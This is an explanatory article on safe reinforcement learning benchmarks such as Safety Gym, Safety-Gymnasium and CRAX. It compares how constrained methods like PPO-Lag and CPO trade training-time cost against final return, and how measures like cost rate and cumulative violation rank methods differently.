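# Training-time cost and final return in safe reinforcement learning benchmarks

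## What is measured during training and at the end

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings, acts and receives a numerical reward, and over many attempts it shifts towards actions that bring more reward. Its rule for choosing actions is called the policy, and is now usually a neural network. Some of the agent's errors can do harm. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot arm learning to assemble a new product, which could damage itself or the factory around it, or hurt people working nearby.

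Safe reinforcement learning measures harm with a number called the cost, which is separate from the reward. The agent has to earn as much reward as it can while keeping its cost below a limit. An agent that meets the limit at the end of training may still have done much harm during training. This hardly matters in a simulator, where collisions break nothing, but a physical robot has real collisions while it learns. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei expected training to move into the real world because people and complex systems are difficult to simulate. They proposed that researchers score the harm done during training as well as the finished policy.

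Safety Gym, which OpenAI released in 2019, gave the field a standard set of tasks. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt and extended it, and the OmniSafe software library let researchers run many methods under the same settings. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) moved the simulation onto graphics processors, which allows far longer training. Most of the tasks are either navigation tasks, in which a simulated robot reaches goals, presses buttons or pushes a box among hazards, or velocity tasks, in which it runs forward under a speed limit.

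The choice of what to measure affects both how much less reward a finished policy earns when its method does less harm during training and whether the published rankings of methods agree.

### The constrained problem

Simulated time runs in steps, and steps make up episodes. An episode in Safety Gym lasts 1,000 steps, after which the scene resets with a new random layout. On each step $t$ the agent receives a reward $r_t$ and a cost $c_t$. The cost in Safety Gym is 1 if the agent did anything unsafe on that step, such as entering a hazard zone or pressing the wrong button, and 0 otherwise. Some CRAX tasks grade the cost instead, so that it grows as a foot sinks deeper into a hazard zone. The sum of rewards in one episode is the return, and the sum of costs is the episodic cost. With $T$ steps in an episode, the agent has to find the policy $\pi$ that solves

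$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t\Big] \le d .$$

The goal is to maximise the expected return while keeping the expected episodic cost at or below the cost limit $d$, which is 25 in most of these benchmarks. This is called a constrained Markov decision process. A Markov decision process models a task in which the next state depends only on the current state and action, and the constrained version adds the cost and its limit.

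A limit on cost at least has a meaning that one can state before training starts. Subtracting the cost from the reward instead requires someone to choose the size of the penalty, and no formula turns a desired level of safety into the right size. Achiam and colleagues tried this with a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a circle. The robot incurred very high costs with a penalty weight of 1 and never learned to earn any reward with a weight of 5.

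The formula constrains average cost, so a policy that has zero cost in nine episodes and a cost of 250 in the tenth still meets a limit of 25. It also applies to a single policy, whereas training produces a long series of them, $\pi_0, \pi_1, \dots, \pi_K$, each a small revision of the one before. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) formulated the stricter problem of maximising the return of the latest policy while every policy up to and including it respects the limit. A method can find the best final policy under the original constraint and still fail this stricter problem badly because its earlier policies far exceeded the limit.

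### The measures

$J_r(\pi)$ is the average return of a policy $\pi$, and $J_c(\pi)$ is its average episodic cost. The final return is $J_r(\pi_K)$ and the final cost is $J_c(\pi_K)$, where $\pi_K$ is the policy at the end of training. Researchers estimate both from a batch of episodes; Tomilin and colleagues use 128.

For the harm done along the way, let $N$ be the number of steps in the whole of training. Then

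$$\text{cumulative cost} = \sum_{t=1}^{N} c_t , \qquad \text{cost rate}\;\; \rho_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} c_t .$$

Ray and colleagues chose the cost rate for Safety Gym, mainly because a lower rate means that fewer unsafe things happened. Tomilin and colleagues chose cumulative violation, which counts only the part of the cost above the limit. If $\hat{C}(n)$ is the episodic cost of the policy as evaluated after $n$ training steps, then

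$$\text{cumulative violation} = \frac{1}{d\,N}\int_{0}^{N} \max\big(\hat{C}(n) - d,\; 0\big)\, dn .$$

A value of 0.5 means that the cost exceeded the limit by 50% on average over training. The name is a little misleading, since the quantity is an average and does not accumulate during training. Stooke and colleagues had earlier used a cumulative measure, the unnormalized sum of the excess over all policy updates.

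The cost rate has a natural threshold. Training for $N$ steps in episodes of $T$ steps takes $N/T$ episodes, so the average episodic cost over the whole of training is the cumulative cost divided by $N/T$, which equals $\rho_c T$. This average is at most $d$ exactly when

$$\rho_c \le \frac{d}{T} = \frac{25}{1000} = 0.025 .$$

A cost rate of 0.025 or less therefore means that the average cost per training episode was within the limit, though individual episodes may have exceeded it. A run that alternates between policies with episodic costs of 50 and 0 has a cost rate of exactly 0.025 but a cumulative violation of 0.5. Ray and colleagues acknowledged that the cost rate does not reflect such oscillations.

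Returns and costs differ in scale between tasks, so before averaging across tasks, researchers often divide each result by a reference value to get a normalised score. The reference value is commonly the result that a method that ignores cost achieves on the same task. Results also vary by chance, so researchers repeat each training run with different random numbers and call each repetition a seed.

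### Two runs with the same cost rate

Suppose two runs each last 10 million steps, with 1,000-step episodes and a limit of 25 on episodic cost. Run A averages a cost of 60 per episode for the first 3 million steps and 20 after that. Run B averages 32 throughout.

Run A consists of 3,000 episodes at a cost of 60 each and 7,000 at 20 each, which gives a cumulative cost of 180,000 + 140,000 = 320,000. Run B consists of 10,000 episodes at 32 each, which gives the same total. Run A exceeds the limit of 25 by 35 for three tenths of training, so its cumulative violation is 0.3 × 35 / 25 = 0.42. Run B exceeds the limit by 7 throughout training, so its cumulative violation is 7 / 25 = 0.28.

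| Measure | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Final cost (limit 25) | 20 | 32 |
| Cumulative cost | 320,000 | 320,000 |
| Cost rate | 0.032 | 0.032 |
| Cumulative violation | 0.42 | 0.28 |

Three reasonable measures rank runs A and B differently. Run A is better on final cost because it ends safe and run B does not. The runs tie on cost rate, and neither meets the threshold of 0.025. Run B is better on cumulative violation.

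The last disagreement arises because episodes below the limit reduce the cost rate but not cumulative violation. Both runs average 32 per episode, which is 7 above the limit of 25, and 7 / 25 is 0.28. Run A spends seven tenths of its training 5 below the limit. Leaving out that shortfall adds 0.7 × 5 / 25 = 0.14, which brings its cumulative violation to 0.42. In general, cumulative violation is at least $\rho_c T/d - 1$, with equality only if the run never drops below the limit.

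Whether a run should get credit for staying below the limit depends on what the cost represents. If each unit of cost is a collision, the two runs caused the same number of collisions, and it seems odd to call one of them worse. If the limit is a level of wear that the designer accepts, only the excess matters. Ray and colleagues rely on the second view when they argue for constraints in general, writing that past some point, lowering the cost no longer makes a system meaningfully safer. Their cost rate nevertheless includes cost below that point.

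The length of training also affects the comparison. If both runs continue unchanged to 20 million steps, run A's cost rate falls to 0.026 and its cumulative violation to 0.21, while run B's stay at 0.032 and 0.28. Run A is now better on every measure, although its first 3 million steps are as bad as before. Safety Gym runs last 10 million steps for the simpler robots and 100 million for a four-legged one; CRAX runs last 500 million. A cost rate or cumulative violation from one benchmark is therefore hard to compare with one from another.

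### What each family of methods guarantees

Most of the methods in these comparisons build on one of two algorithms that do not account for cost. Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) searches for the update that most improves the estimated return while keeping the new policy close to the old one. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) achieves a similar effect with less computation by clipping its objective so that large policy changes bring no further gain. On their own, TRPO and PPO serve as unconstrained baselines. The safe methods differ in how they account for cost and, above all, in whether they offer a training-time guarantee, which is a bound on cost that holds for the policies used during training as well as the final one.

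Lagrangian methods subtract the cost, times an adjustable weight $\lambda$, from the reward. After each batch of experience the weight moves by the rule

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + K\,(J_c - d)\big),$$

where $K$ sets the speed, so the weight rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. Applied to PPO and TRPO, this gives PPO-Lag and TRPO-Lag. Theorems show that such methods converge to a policy that meets the limit, under certain assumptions, but as Achiam and colleagues point out, only the policy at convergence has that guarantee. Stooke and colleagues add that the proofs require the weight to change more slowly than the policy, which leaves room for many unsafe policies before the penalty takes full effect.

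PID-Lagrangian methods keep this scheme but change the rule for the weight. Stooke and colleagues observed that the ordinary rule adds up past excesses, which makes it an integral controller. It reacts late because the weight keeps growing until the cost has dropped back to the limit, so the cost overshoots, then undershoots, and may oscillate for the rest of training. Their rule adds a term proportional to the present excess and a term that responds to any rise in cost, even below the limit. In their experiments, these terms damped the oscillations and kept returns high where speeding up the ordinary rule had lowered them. These results are empirical, and the method does not guarantee a bound on the cost of any policy during training.

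A different approach puts the limit inside each update. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), the method of Achiam and colleagues, looks for the best policy near the current one whose estimated cost is within the limit. They proved that if the algorithm solves this problem exactly, the next policy satisfies

$$J_c(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\;\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2} .$$

Here $\delta$ is the largest permitted distance between the two policies. The discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, gives later costs less weight, so $J_c$ here is a discounted sum, whereas the benchmarks use a plain sum. The term $\epsilon$ is the largest change in expected future cost, over all states, from choosing one action with the new policy instead of the old one. The guarantee applies during training, but it is weak. If $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, for example, the fraction is about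 1,400 times $\epsilon$. With a cost of at most 1 per step, no policy can have a discounted cost above 100, so the bound rules out nothing once $\epsilon$ exceeds about 0.07.

The theorem also applies to an exact update, which is not computed in practice. For neural networks, CPO uses a linear approximation of the cost and estimates the quantities it needs from samples. When the resulting policy exceeds the cost limit and no safe update is available, CPO takes a recovery step that aims only to lower the cost. Achiam and colleagues recommended tightening the constraint to leave a margin for these errors.

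Three relatives of CPO inherit the same gap between theorem and program:

- Projection-based constrained policy optimisation (PCPO), from Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020), in *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization*, first takes a TRPO step that ignores cost and then moves to the nearest policy that meets the limit. From a safe policy the bound is the same as CPO's. From an unsafe one it loosens as the excess grows. The practical version again relies on approximations.
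- First order constrained optimization in policy space (FOCOPS), from Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, works out the ideal next policy without asking whether a neural network can represent it, and then trains the network to imitate it. The bound holds for the ideal policy, provided that the current one is safe. It does not cover the imitation.
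- Constrained update projection (CUP), from Yang, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization*, improves and then projects, as PCPO does, but with simpler optimisation. Its bound includes a constant that grows with the number of possible states. A simulated robot with continuous positions and speeds has infinitely many.

The practical versions of FOCOPS and CUP adjust a cost weight by nearly the same rule as a Lagrangian method, raising it after the cost has exceeded the limit. They should therefore behave more like PPO-Lag during training than their theorems imply.

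Penalty methods avoid the need to adjust a weight on cost during training. *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presents P3O, which adds to PPO's clipped objective a penalty that applies only while the estimated cost is above the limit. With a large enough, but finite, penalty factor, the penalised problem has the same best policy as the constrained one, but this result does not bound the cost of the policies during training. CRPO uses neither a weight nor a penalty. As Tomilin and colleagues describe it, CRPO takes a step to improve reward when the estimated cost is within the limit and a step to reduce cost when it is not. Like P3O, it acts to reduce cost only after the estimate exceeds the limit.

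Sauté, a state augmentation method, adds the unused part of the cost limit to the agent's observations as a budget, and replaces the reward with a penalty once the budget runs out. Simmer, a later variant, changes the size of the budget on a schedule, so training can start with a small one. If the penalty is severe enough, the best policy for the altered task keeps practically every episode within the budget, which is a stronger condition than keeping the average cost within it. Until the agent learns that policy, however, nothing prevents it from exceeding the budget.

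Early termination caps the cost of each training episode by ending the episode as soon as its cost passes the limit. With a cost of 0 or 1 per step, no training episode can end more than one unit above the limit. This bound holds for any policy, however badly trained, and needs no theorem about updates. But it applies only to individual episodes, and shorter episodes mean more episodes in the same number of steps. An agent that reaches the cost limit of 25 in the first 100 steps and then starts again stays within the limit every time, yet its cost rate is 0.25 per step, ten times the threshold for full-length episodes. Over 10 million steps, it accumulates a cost of 2.5 million.

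## Safety Gym: the first comparison, 2019

Before 2019, researchers usually tested a new safe method on tasks they chose themselves, and they had no common way to score the harm done during training. Some, including Achiam and colleagues in the paper introducing CPO, plotted episodic cost over training and judged by eye which method had fewer or smaller spikes above the limit. Others counted how often the agent entered an unsafe state. Ray and colleagues argued for counting, and for doing so throughout training instead of only in separate test episodes. In November 2019 they released Safety Gym with a comparison of five methods on its tasks.

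### The tasks

Each task combines a robot, a job and a density of hazards. The simplest robot, Point, moves in a plane and has one control for turning and one for driving forwards or backwards. Car has two independently driven wheels, which it must coordinate to turn or go straight. Doggo has four legs with three controls each, so it has to learn to walk while it learns the job.

| Job | What earns reward | What is unsafe at level 1 | What level 2 adds |
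|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Reaching a series of target areas | Hazard zones on the floor | More hazard zones, and fragile vases |
| Button | Pressing whichever button lights up | Hazard zones, moving objects ("gremlins") and the wrong buttons | More hazard zones and gremlins |
| Push | Pushing a box into a target area | Hazard zones | More hazard zones, and fixed pillars |

Safety Gym combines three robots, three jobs and two hazard densities to make 18 constrained tasks. Another nine tasks contain no hazards, so researchers can check whether a method learns the job before they add a constraint. The agent earns a bonus for progress, such as moving towards the target. Because the layout changes with every episode, the agent cannot memorise a safe route and has to learn to avoid hazards wherever they appear.

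Safety Gym assigns a cost of 1 to any unsafe step, so very different accidents count as equally bad. Achiam (2021), in *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, called the hazards crude representations of those in robotics. In his view, Safety Gym can test whether a learning procedure works well, but not whether a system is safe to deploy.

### The training runs

Ray and colleagues compared two unconstrained baselines, PPO and TRPO, with three constrained methods, PPO-Lag, TRPO-Lag and CPO. All five used neural networks of the same size, and the constrained methods had a cost limit of 25. Each training run lasted 10 million steps for the Point and Car robots and 100 million for Doggo. With three seeds for each method on each task, the study had 270 training runs and almost 11 billion simulated steps, five sixths of them for Doggo.

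Few groups had enough computing power to run all 18 tasks, so the study recommended a subset of six for the others. The subset includes every robot, job and hazard level at least once, but it is easier than the full set because four of its six tasks use Point and five are at level 1. For example, TRPO-Lag's return is 57% of PPO's on the subset and 33% on all 18 tasks.

The reference value for normalised scores was the result of unconstrained PPO on the same task. Without this step, the averages would mostly reflect the button tasks: the highest episodic costs in the learning curves are below 100 for Point on the level 1 Goal task and roughly 300 for Car on the level 1 Button task. For final cost the study compared only the part above the limit:

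$$\text{normalised violation} = \frac{\max(0,\; J_c - d)}{J_c^{\text{PPO}} - d} .$$

With a cost limit of 25, if PPO ends training with an episodic cost of 125 and another method ends with 45, the other method's normalised violation is 20 / 100 = 0.2. PPO scores 1 on return, violation and cost rate by definition.

### Why cost rate, and how to rank methods

Ray and colleagues called their choice of cost rate "nonobvious and potentially controversial". They preferred it to cumulative cost because it allows comparisons between runs of different lengths, although they noted that a much longer run can average away early harm. They also preferred it to a measure of excess cost because equal amounts of cost usually carry equal risk.

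In *Embedding Safety into RL*, Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2024) sum the cost above the limit, as Stooke and colleagues had done, and call the sum "cost regret". According to *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), many benchmarks leave out training and compare only the return and cost of the finished policy.

Ray and colleagues conceded that cost rate hides oscillation, a weakness that matters for the methods they tested. A year later, Stooke and colleagues trained a Lagrangian method on a Doggo button task with a cost limit of 200, and its cost swung above and below the limit throughout training. A measure that counts only cost above the limit would make Lagrangian methods look somewhat worse than they do in the 2019 results.

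To rank methods, the study used return, final cost and cost rate together:

- A method that breaks the cost limit at the end of training is worse than any method that meets it.
- If two methods both meet the limit after equally long training, one dominates the other if it is better on return or cost rate and no worse on the other measure.

For averages over many tasks, a method meets the limit if its average violation is zero or within noise of zero. The allowance for noise is needed because the violation score cannot be negative. If a method's final cost scatters evenly around the limit of 25, runs that end slightly above it get a positive score and runs that end below it get zero, so the average is positive.

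The rule puts meeting the cost limit ahead of return. A robot that never moves or touches anything ranks above one that does its task very well at an average cost of 40. The rule also leaves many pairs of methods unranked. Neither method dominates if one has the higher return and the other the lower cost rate, and two methods that both break the limit are not ranked against each other. In the 2019 results, CPO and unconstrained PPO both broke the limit, so the rule does not rank them, although CPO incurred about a third less cost during training.

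### Results on all 18 tasks

| Method | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| PPO-Lag | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lag | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

The two Lagrangian methods ended training close to the cost limit and incurred about a quarter of PPO's cost during training, but they earned only a quarter to a third of its return. CPO kept more than three quarters of PPO's return but removed only about 40% of PPO's excess cost. Its cost rate was about two and a half times that of the Lagrangian methods. The ranking rule places CPO below both, regardless of its return.

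On the full set, TRPO-Lag has the higher return and PPO-Lag the lower cost rate, so neither Lagrangian method dominates the other. On the recommended six-task subset, TRPO-Lag dominates, with a return of 0.565 against 0.38 and a cost rate of 0.322 against 0.323. The result changes because of a 0.001 difference in cost rate, which is far too small to mean anything with three seeds. A researcher who used only the smaller subset would have concluded that TRPO-Lag is better on both measures, which the full benchmark does not support.

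A method with a normalised cost rate of about 0.25 may still have exceeded the limit during training. Suppose that PPO has a cost rate of 0.3 on some task, which is about the highest level in the learning curves. A method with a quarter of that has a cost rate of 0.075, or 75 unsafe steps in an average training episode, which is three times the limit. If PPO's cost rate is 0.06 instead, the same normalised score means 15 unsafe steps per episode, well within the limit. The averages therefore show how safe each method was relative to PPO, but not directly whether any of them trained safely.

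Ray and colleagues also saw a limit to what methods of this type can achieve. All five discard their experience after each update, and none builds a model of its environment that could predict an accident, so they have to keep having accidents to learn about them. The researchers suggested that methods that reuse past experience, or learn a model of the environment, might do better.

### Denser hazards and harder robots

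The averages over 18 tasks combine tasks where the safe methods do fairly well with tasks where they learn almost nothing. Each cell below gives normalised return, violation and cost rate, in that order.

| Tasks | PPO-Lag | TRPO-Lag | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 0.354 / 0.034 / 0.299 | 0.509 / 0.024 / 0.336 | 0.946 / 0.757 / 0.725 |
| Level 2 | 0.126 / 0.019 / 0.19 | 0.153 / 0.013 / 0.195 | 0.621 / 0.428 / 0.566 |
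| Point | 0.348 / 0.054 / 0.278 | 0.565 / 0.014 / 0.274 | 1.005 / 0.353 / 0.514 |
| Car | 0.373 / 0.004 / 0.238 | 0.374 / 0.022 / 0.244 | 0.794 / 0.361 / 0.545 |
| Doggo | 0.0 / 0.021 / 0.218 | 0.054 / 0.019 / 0.277 | 0.552 / 1.065 / 0.878 |

From level 1 to level 2, return relative to PPO's on the same tasks falls by 64% for PPO-Lag and by 70% for TRPO-Lag. Because the scores are relative, the general difficulty of level 2 does not fully explain the drop. A safe agent has to find a way around the extra hazards, which PPO can drive straight through. It also has to change its behaviour much more to stay within the limit, which remains at 25 although the scene contains many more things to hit.

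All three safe methods have lower normalised cost rates at level 2, but the drop may come entirely from the PPO reference value rather than from safer training. If PPO averages a cost of 60 per episode on an easy task and 200 on a dense one, a method that averages 25 on both scores 0.42 on the first and 0.125 on the second. CPO's lower violation at level 2 may have the same cause.

The choice of robot matters even more. With Doggo, PPO-Lag earns nothing on average and TRPO-Lag earns about a twentieth of PPO's return. PPO and TRPO both learn to walk and earn high returns when they can ignore cost, and the Lagrangian methods earn respectable returns on several Point tasks, so neither walking nor the constraint alone explains the low returns. Ray and colleagues concluded that the methods struggle to learn walking and safety together, but did not establish why. One possibility is that the penalty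 discourages movement before the robot can steer. An early, clumsy gait takes Doggo into hazards more or less at random. Standing still avoids them but earns no reward, which is consistent with PPO-Lag's score of zero.

Under the ranking rule, PPO-Lag nevertheless beats CPO on the Doggo tasks, though neither result would be of much practical use. CPO achieves 55% of PPO's return there and incurs 88% of PPO's cost during training. Its final excess cost is slightly higher than that of PPO, which is not trained to avoid hazards.

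The Point results also depend on the reference method. CPO appears to match PPO's return at half the training cost, but CPO is a modified form of TRPO, and its return is only about 70% of unconstrained TRPO's 1.436 on these tasks. TRPO-Lag's return is about 39% of TRPO's, and PPO-Lag's is 35% of PPO's, so most of TRPO-Lag's apparent lead over PPO-Lag with this robot comes from the stronger underlying algorithm rather than better handling of cost. These percentages are ratios of averages and are only approximate.

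### Why CPO broke the limit

Of the three safe methods compared, only CPO had a training-time guarantee, yet it caused the most harm during training and finished above the limit on nearly every task. OpenAI's release announcement, *Safety Gym* (2019), described Lagrangian methods as "surprisingly better than CPO, overturning a previous result in the field".

The previous result came from the 2017 paper that introduced CPO, in which Achiam and colleagues tested it against a Lagrangian method on two tasks. In one, the agent earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower safe area. In the other, it collected apples and had to avoid bombs. For a fair comparison, the Lagrangian method used the same trust-region updates as CPO. On the simpler tasks, CPO held its cost almost exactly at the limit. The Lagrangian method usually ended within the limit but exceeded it during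 training, most visibly when a four-legged robot suddenly learned to run and the weight on cost could not rise fast enough. Joshua Achiam was a lead author of both studies, so careless use of CPO by rivals cannot explain the reversal.

Ray and colleagues attributed the failure to approximation error and inferred that Safety Gym is harder than the tasks on which researchers had tested CPO before. The approximation lies in how CPO predicts the cost of a policy that it has not yet tried. It requires that

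$$J_c(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi_k,\; a \sim \pi}\big[A_c(s,a)\big] \;\le\; d .$$

The first term is the measured cost of the current policy $\pi_k$. The second estimates how much the cost will change under the candidate policy $\pi$. $A_c(s,a)$ is the extra future cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ instead of acting as the current policy would on average. The estimate uses actions from the candidate policy but states from the current one. If the candidate policy drives a little faster and ends up in states that the current policy rarely visits, the estimate gives those states too little weight.

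In his thesis, Achiam gave a more specific diagnosis. The results indicated that CPO had kept the estimated cost within the limit, as it should, and he surmised that the fault lay in the estimate, which was a poor guide to the true cost. This does not contradict the theorem, whose bound is loose enough to allow such an error.

The update rules may explain why Lagrangian methods coped even though they also rely on approximate updates, although the study did not test this. Suppose that CPO always underestimates the cost of its next policy by 10. It aims for a cost of 25 and gets 35. The same thing happens at the next update, because CPO recalculates the weight on cost each time without correcting for the previous error. A Lagrangian method keeps its weight from one update to the next and raises it for as long as the measured cost is above 25, so it needs only measurements and enough time, not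 accurate predictions. In 2017 Achiam and colleagues had presented CPO's recalculation as an advantage because it avoids the delay while a weight builds up, but it seems to be an advantage only when the predictions are good.

Milosevic and colleagues later pointed to two other causes, noisy estimates and a constraint that affects CPO's updates only once the policy is already close to the limit. Noise is plausible because, for Point and Car, each update in the 2019 study used 30,000 steps, or 30 episodes, each with a different layout. If episodic cost has a standard deviation of 50, the average of 30 episodes has a standard error of about 9, more than a third of the limit. But noise alone should scatter the cost on both sides of the limit, and it is hard to see how it could produce an average excess more than half as large as PPO's.

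A faulty recovery step would better explain a lasting excess in cost. *Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that, in separate Safety Gym experiments, CPO's recovery step failed to lower the cost, and CPO learned unsafe policies on harder tasks such as those using the Car robot. PCPO relies on similar approximations but explored safely in the same experiments, which is evidence against the idea that approximation error makes every method of this kind unsafe.

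Ray and colleagues' 2019 version of CPO also lacked a safeguard that Achiam and colleagues had used in 2017. Achiam's group had trained a predictor of whether the agent was about to enter an unsafe state and added its output to the cost, which made CPO act as if the limit were tighter. In their tests, this almost completely made up for the approximation errors. Leaving the predictor out may have put CPO at a disadvantage in 2019. But CPO had come close to meeting the limit in 2017 even without it, so the omission is unlikely to be the whole explanation unless the errors are much larger in Safety Gym.

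Tightening the cost limit directly can also reduce violations. *AutoCost* (2023), which aims for zero violations, reports that CPO came near zero violations with a cost limit of −0.1 and reached zero with −1.0, but its task performance dropped significantly in both cases. No policy can have a negative cost, so every policy exceeds these limits and CPO's updates go toward reducing cost.

### Tuning and the number of seeds

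Ray and colleagues tuned the learning rates and other hyperparameters by hand for each type of method until performance was reasonable. They warned readers not to take the results as the best that each type could do. They ran three seeds per task, and their summary tables give averages without margins of error.

The warning deserves more weight than such warnings usually get. When Achiam later reviewed research on rewards that encourage agents to explore, he pointed to a study in which many apparent advances disappeared once the methods were compared on more equal terms. He suspected that further gains in that area would come from better tuning rather than new concepts. Unequal tuning could have distorted the 2017 comparison of CPO with a Lagrangian method just as easily as the 2019 one.

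Tuning errors could explain some of the 2019 findings more easily than others. The differences between PPO-Lag and TRPO-Lag are small, and their order changes with the set of tasks. The gap between CPO and the Lagrangian methods is much larger. In every group of tasks, CPO's final violation is at least six times that of either Lagrangian method, and it would take a serious tuning error to produce a gap of that size.

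Still, the gap may be partly due to this implementation of CPO. When Ji and colleagues compared the methods again in 2023, with new code and more tasks, both CPO and PPO-Lag oscillated around the limit during training, PPO-Lag more noticeably.

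## Safety-Gymnasium: more tasks, and one algorithm in several implementations

Safety Gym depended on mujoco-py, a Python interface to the MuJoCo physics simulator. Its developers stopped updating mujoco-py after 2021. Ji and colleagues built their replacement, Safety-Gymnasium, directly on MuJoCo. They released it with SafePO, a library of 16 algorithms, and compared them on 54 tasks. They also ran CPO and three other methods in older code, which helps to distinguish the faults of the CPO algorithm from those of OpenAI's 2019 implementation.

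### What changed from Safety Gym

Safety-Gymnasium keeps the Point, Car and Doggo robots and the Goal, Button and Push tasks. It adds a second four-legged robot, Ant, and a Racecar that steers with its front wheels. It also adds a navigation task, Circle, in which the robot earns reward for moving fast along a circle and incurs cost when it crosses walls that cut off part of the circle.

Some changes also affect the old tasks. Ji and colleagues adjusted the physical parameters of Point and Car, which had oscillated too much when moving, and fixed a simulated distance sensor that could not detect low-lying objects. A 2023 score for Car on the Goal task is therefore not directly comparable with one from 2019, even with the same algorithm and cost limit. Ji and colleagues also criticised Safety Gym's cost of 0 or 1 as too coarse, since a robot that nudges a vase incurs the same cost as one that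 hits it hard.

The velocity tasks use six standard simulated bodies, from a one-legged Hopper to a Humanoid. Such tasks were already common in safe reinforcement learning research, but Ji and colleagues found no official library for them.

Of SafePO's 16 algorithms, six ignore cost and two are safe methods for robots with several controllers. The main comparison uses the other eight: PPO-Lag, TRPO-Lag, CPO, PCPO, CUP, FOCOPS, CPPO-PID (the PID-Lagrangian method applied to PPO) and RCPO (another Lagrangian method).

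For each method and task, the main tables give the final return divided by PPO's and the final episodic cost divided by the limit of 25. A cost score of 1.6 means an episodic cost of 40. This score is easier to interpret than the one Ray and colleagues used, which divided by PPO's excess cost and made it hard to tell whether a method was safe in absolute terms. But the tables don't include the cost rate or any other measure of harm during training.

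### The speed limit sets most of the loss in return

On the velocity tasks, PPO's episodic cost averages about 740, almost 30 times the limit, while PPO-Lag's averages 13, about half the limit. Ji and colleagues report that PPO-Lag reduces cost by 98% and return by 45%.

Most of that loss comes from the task rather than from PPO-Lag. According to Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Velocity* documentation, the speed limit is half the top speed that PPO reached after a million training steps. The agent incurs a cost of 1 on every step above that speed. If return were proportional to speed, an agent that stayed exactly at the limit would earn about half of PPO's return, and PPO-Lag earns 55%.

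The other methods come close to the same figure, with average returns on the six tasks ranging from 45% of PPO's for PCPO to 61% for CPPO-PID. Returns are higher on Humanoid, at 64% to 73% of PPO's, probably because the agent also earns reward for staying upright, which a speed limit does not take away. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, all eight methods earn less than half of PPO's return. The PPO agent in the comparison may have trained for longer than the one used to set the speed limit, and become faster.

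Ji and colleagues report that every safe method keeps its average cost within the limit on these tasks. This is true when cost is averaged over the six tasks, but four of the 48 individual results exceed the limit. The largest is TRPO-Lag's cost on Humanoid, at 2.38 times the limit.

Safety-Gymnasium also changed the speed limits in the second version of the tasks. It roughly doubled the limit for Hopper, raised it almost fivefold for Swimmer and lowered it by 40% for Humanoid, so a safe agent's returns in the two versions are not comparable.

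Ji and colleagues also compared multi-agent versions of PPO-Lag and CPO on velocity tasks in which separate agents control parts of one body, such as the front and back legs of Ant. The PPO-Lag version met the limit on seven of eight tasks, and on six of them its episodic cost was below 1, far below the limit. Its one failure was on a two-part Swimmer, where its episodic cost was almost 60. That task appears among the raw scores but not in the table of normalised scores. The CPO version exceeded the limit on four of the eight tasks.

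### On navigation tasks, more than half of the results exceed the limit

The navigation results vary much more. The table below shows average scores over all 20 level 1 navigation tasks, which combine five robots with four jobs. The second column of returns leaves out Push with the Point robot because its reference score is unusable.

| Method | Return | Return without Point Push | Cost (limit = 1) | Tasks over the limit, out of 20 |
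|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 7.89 | 20 |
| PPO-Lag | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.84 | 6 |
| TRPO-Lag | 0.64 | 0.63 | 1.23 | 12 |
| CPPO-PID | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.20 | 11 |
| RCPO | 0.78 | 0.55 | 1.33 | 13 |
| CPO | 0.67 | 0.59 | 1.32 | 12 |
| PCPO | 0.40 | 0.33 | 1.17 | 11 |
| CUP | 0.41 | 0.31 | 1.58 | 9 |
| FOCOPS | 0.35 | 0.31 | 1.66 | 13 |

The eight safe methods exceed the limit in 87 of 160 results. Ten of these are within 10% of the limit, which could easily be noise, but 32 are more than twice the limit. Only PPO-Lag has an average cost below the limit, and it still exceeds the limit on six tasks.

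PPO-Lag's average cost is lower because the robots did very little in some tasks. It has zero cost on four tasks, with normalised returns of 0.13 on Push with Ant, 0.09 on Push with Doggo, −0.40 on Push with Racecar and 0.05 on Goal with Doggo. These zeros offset the tasks where its cost ends well above the limit, such as Circle with Ant, at 2.56.

CUP exceeds the cost limit on fewer tasks than any method except PPO-Lag, but it has the second-highest average cost because its violations are large. On Button, its final cost is more than five times the limit with both Car and Racecar, and it earns almost no return with either.

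Ji and colleagues attribute the wider scatter to the randomness of the navigation tasks, whose layouts change from one episode to the next. The scores also come from only 10 evaluation iterations with a few seeds, and the tables give no margins of error. When two methods have similar scores on a navigation task, their order is therefore weak evidence of which is better.

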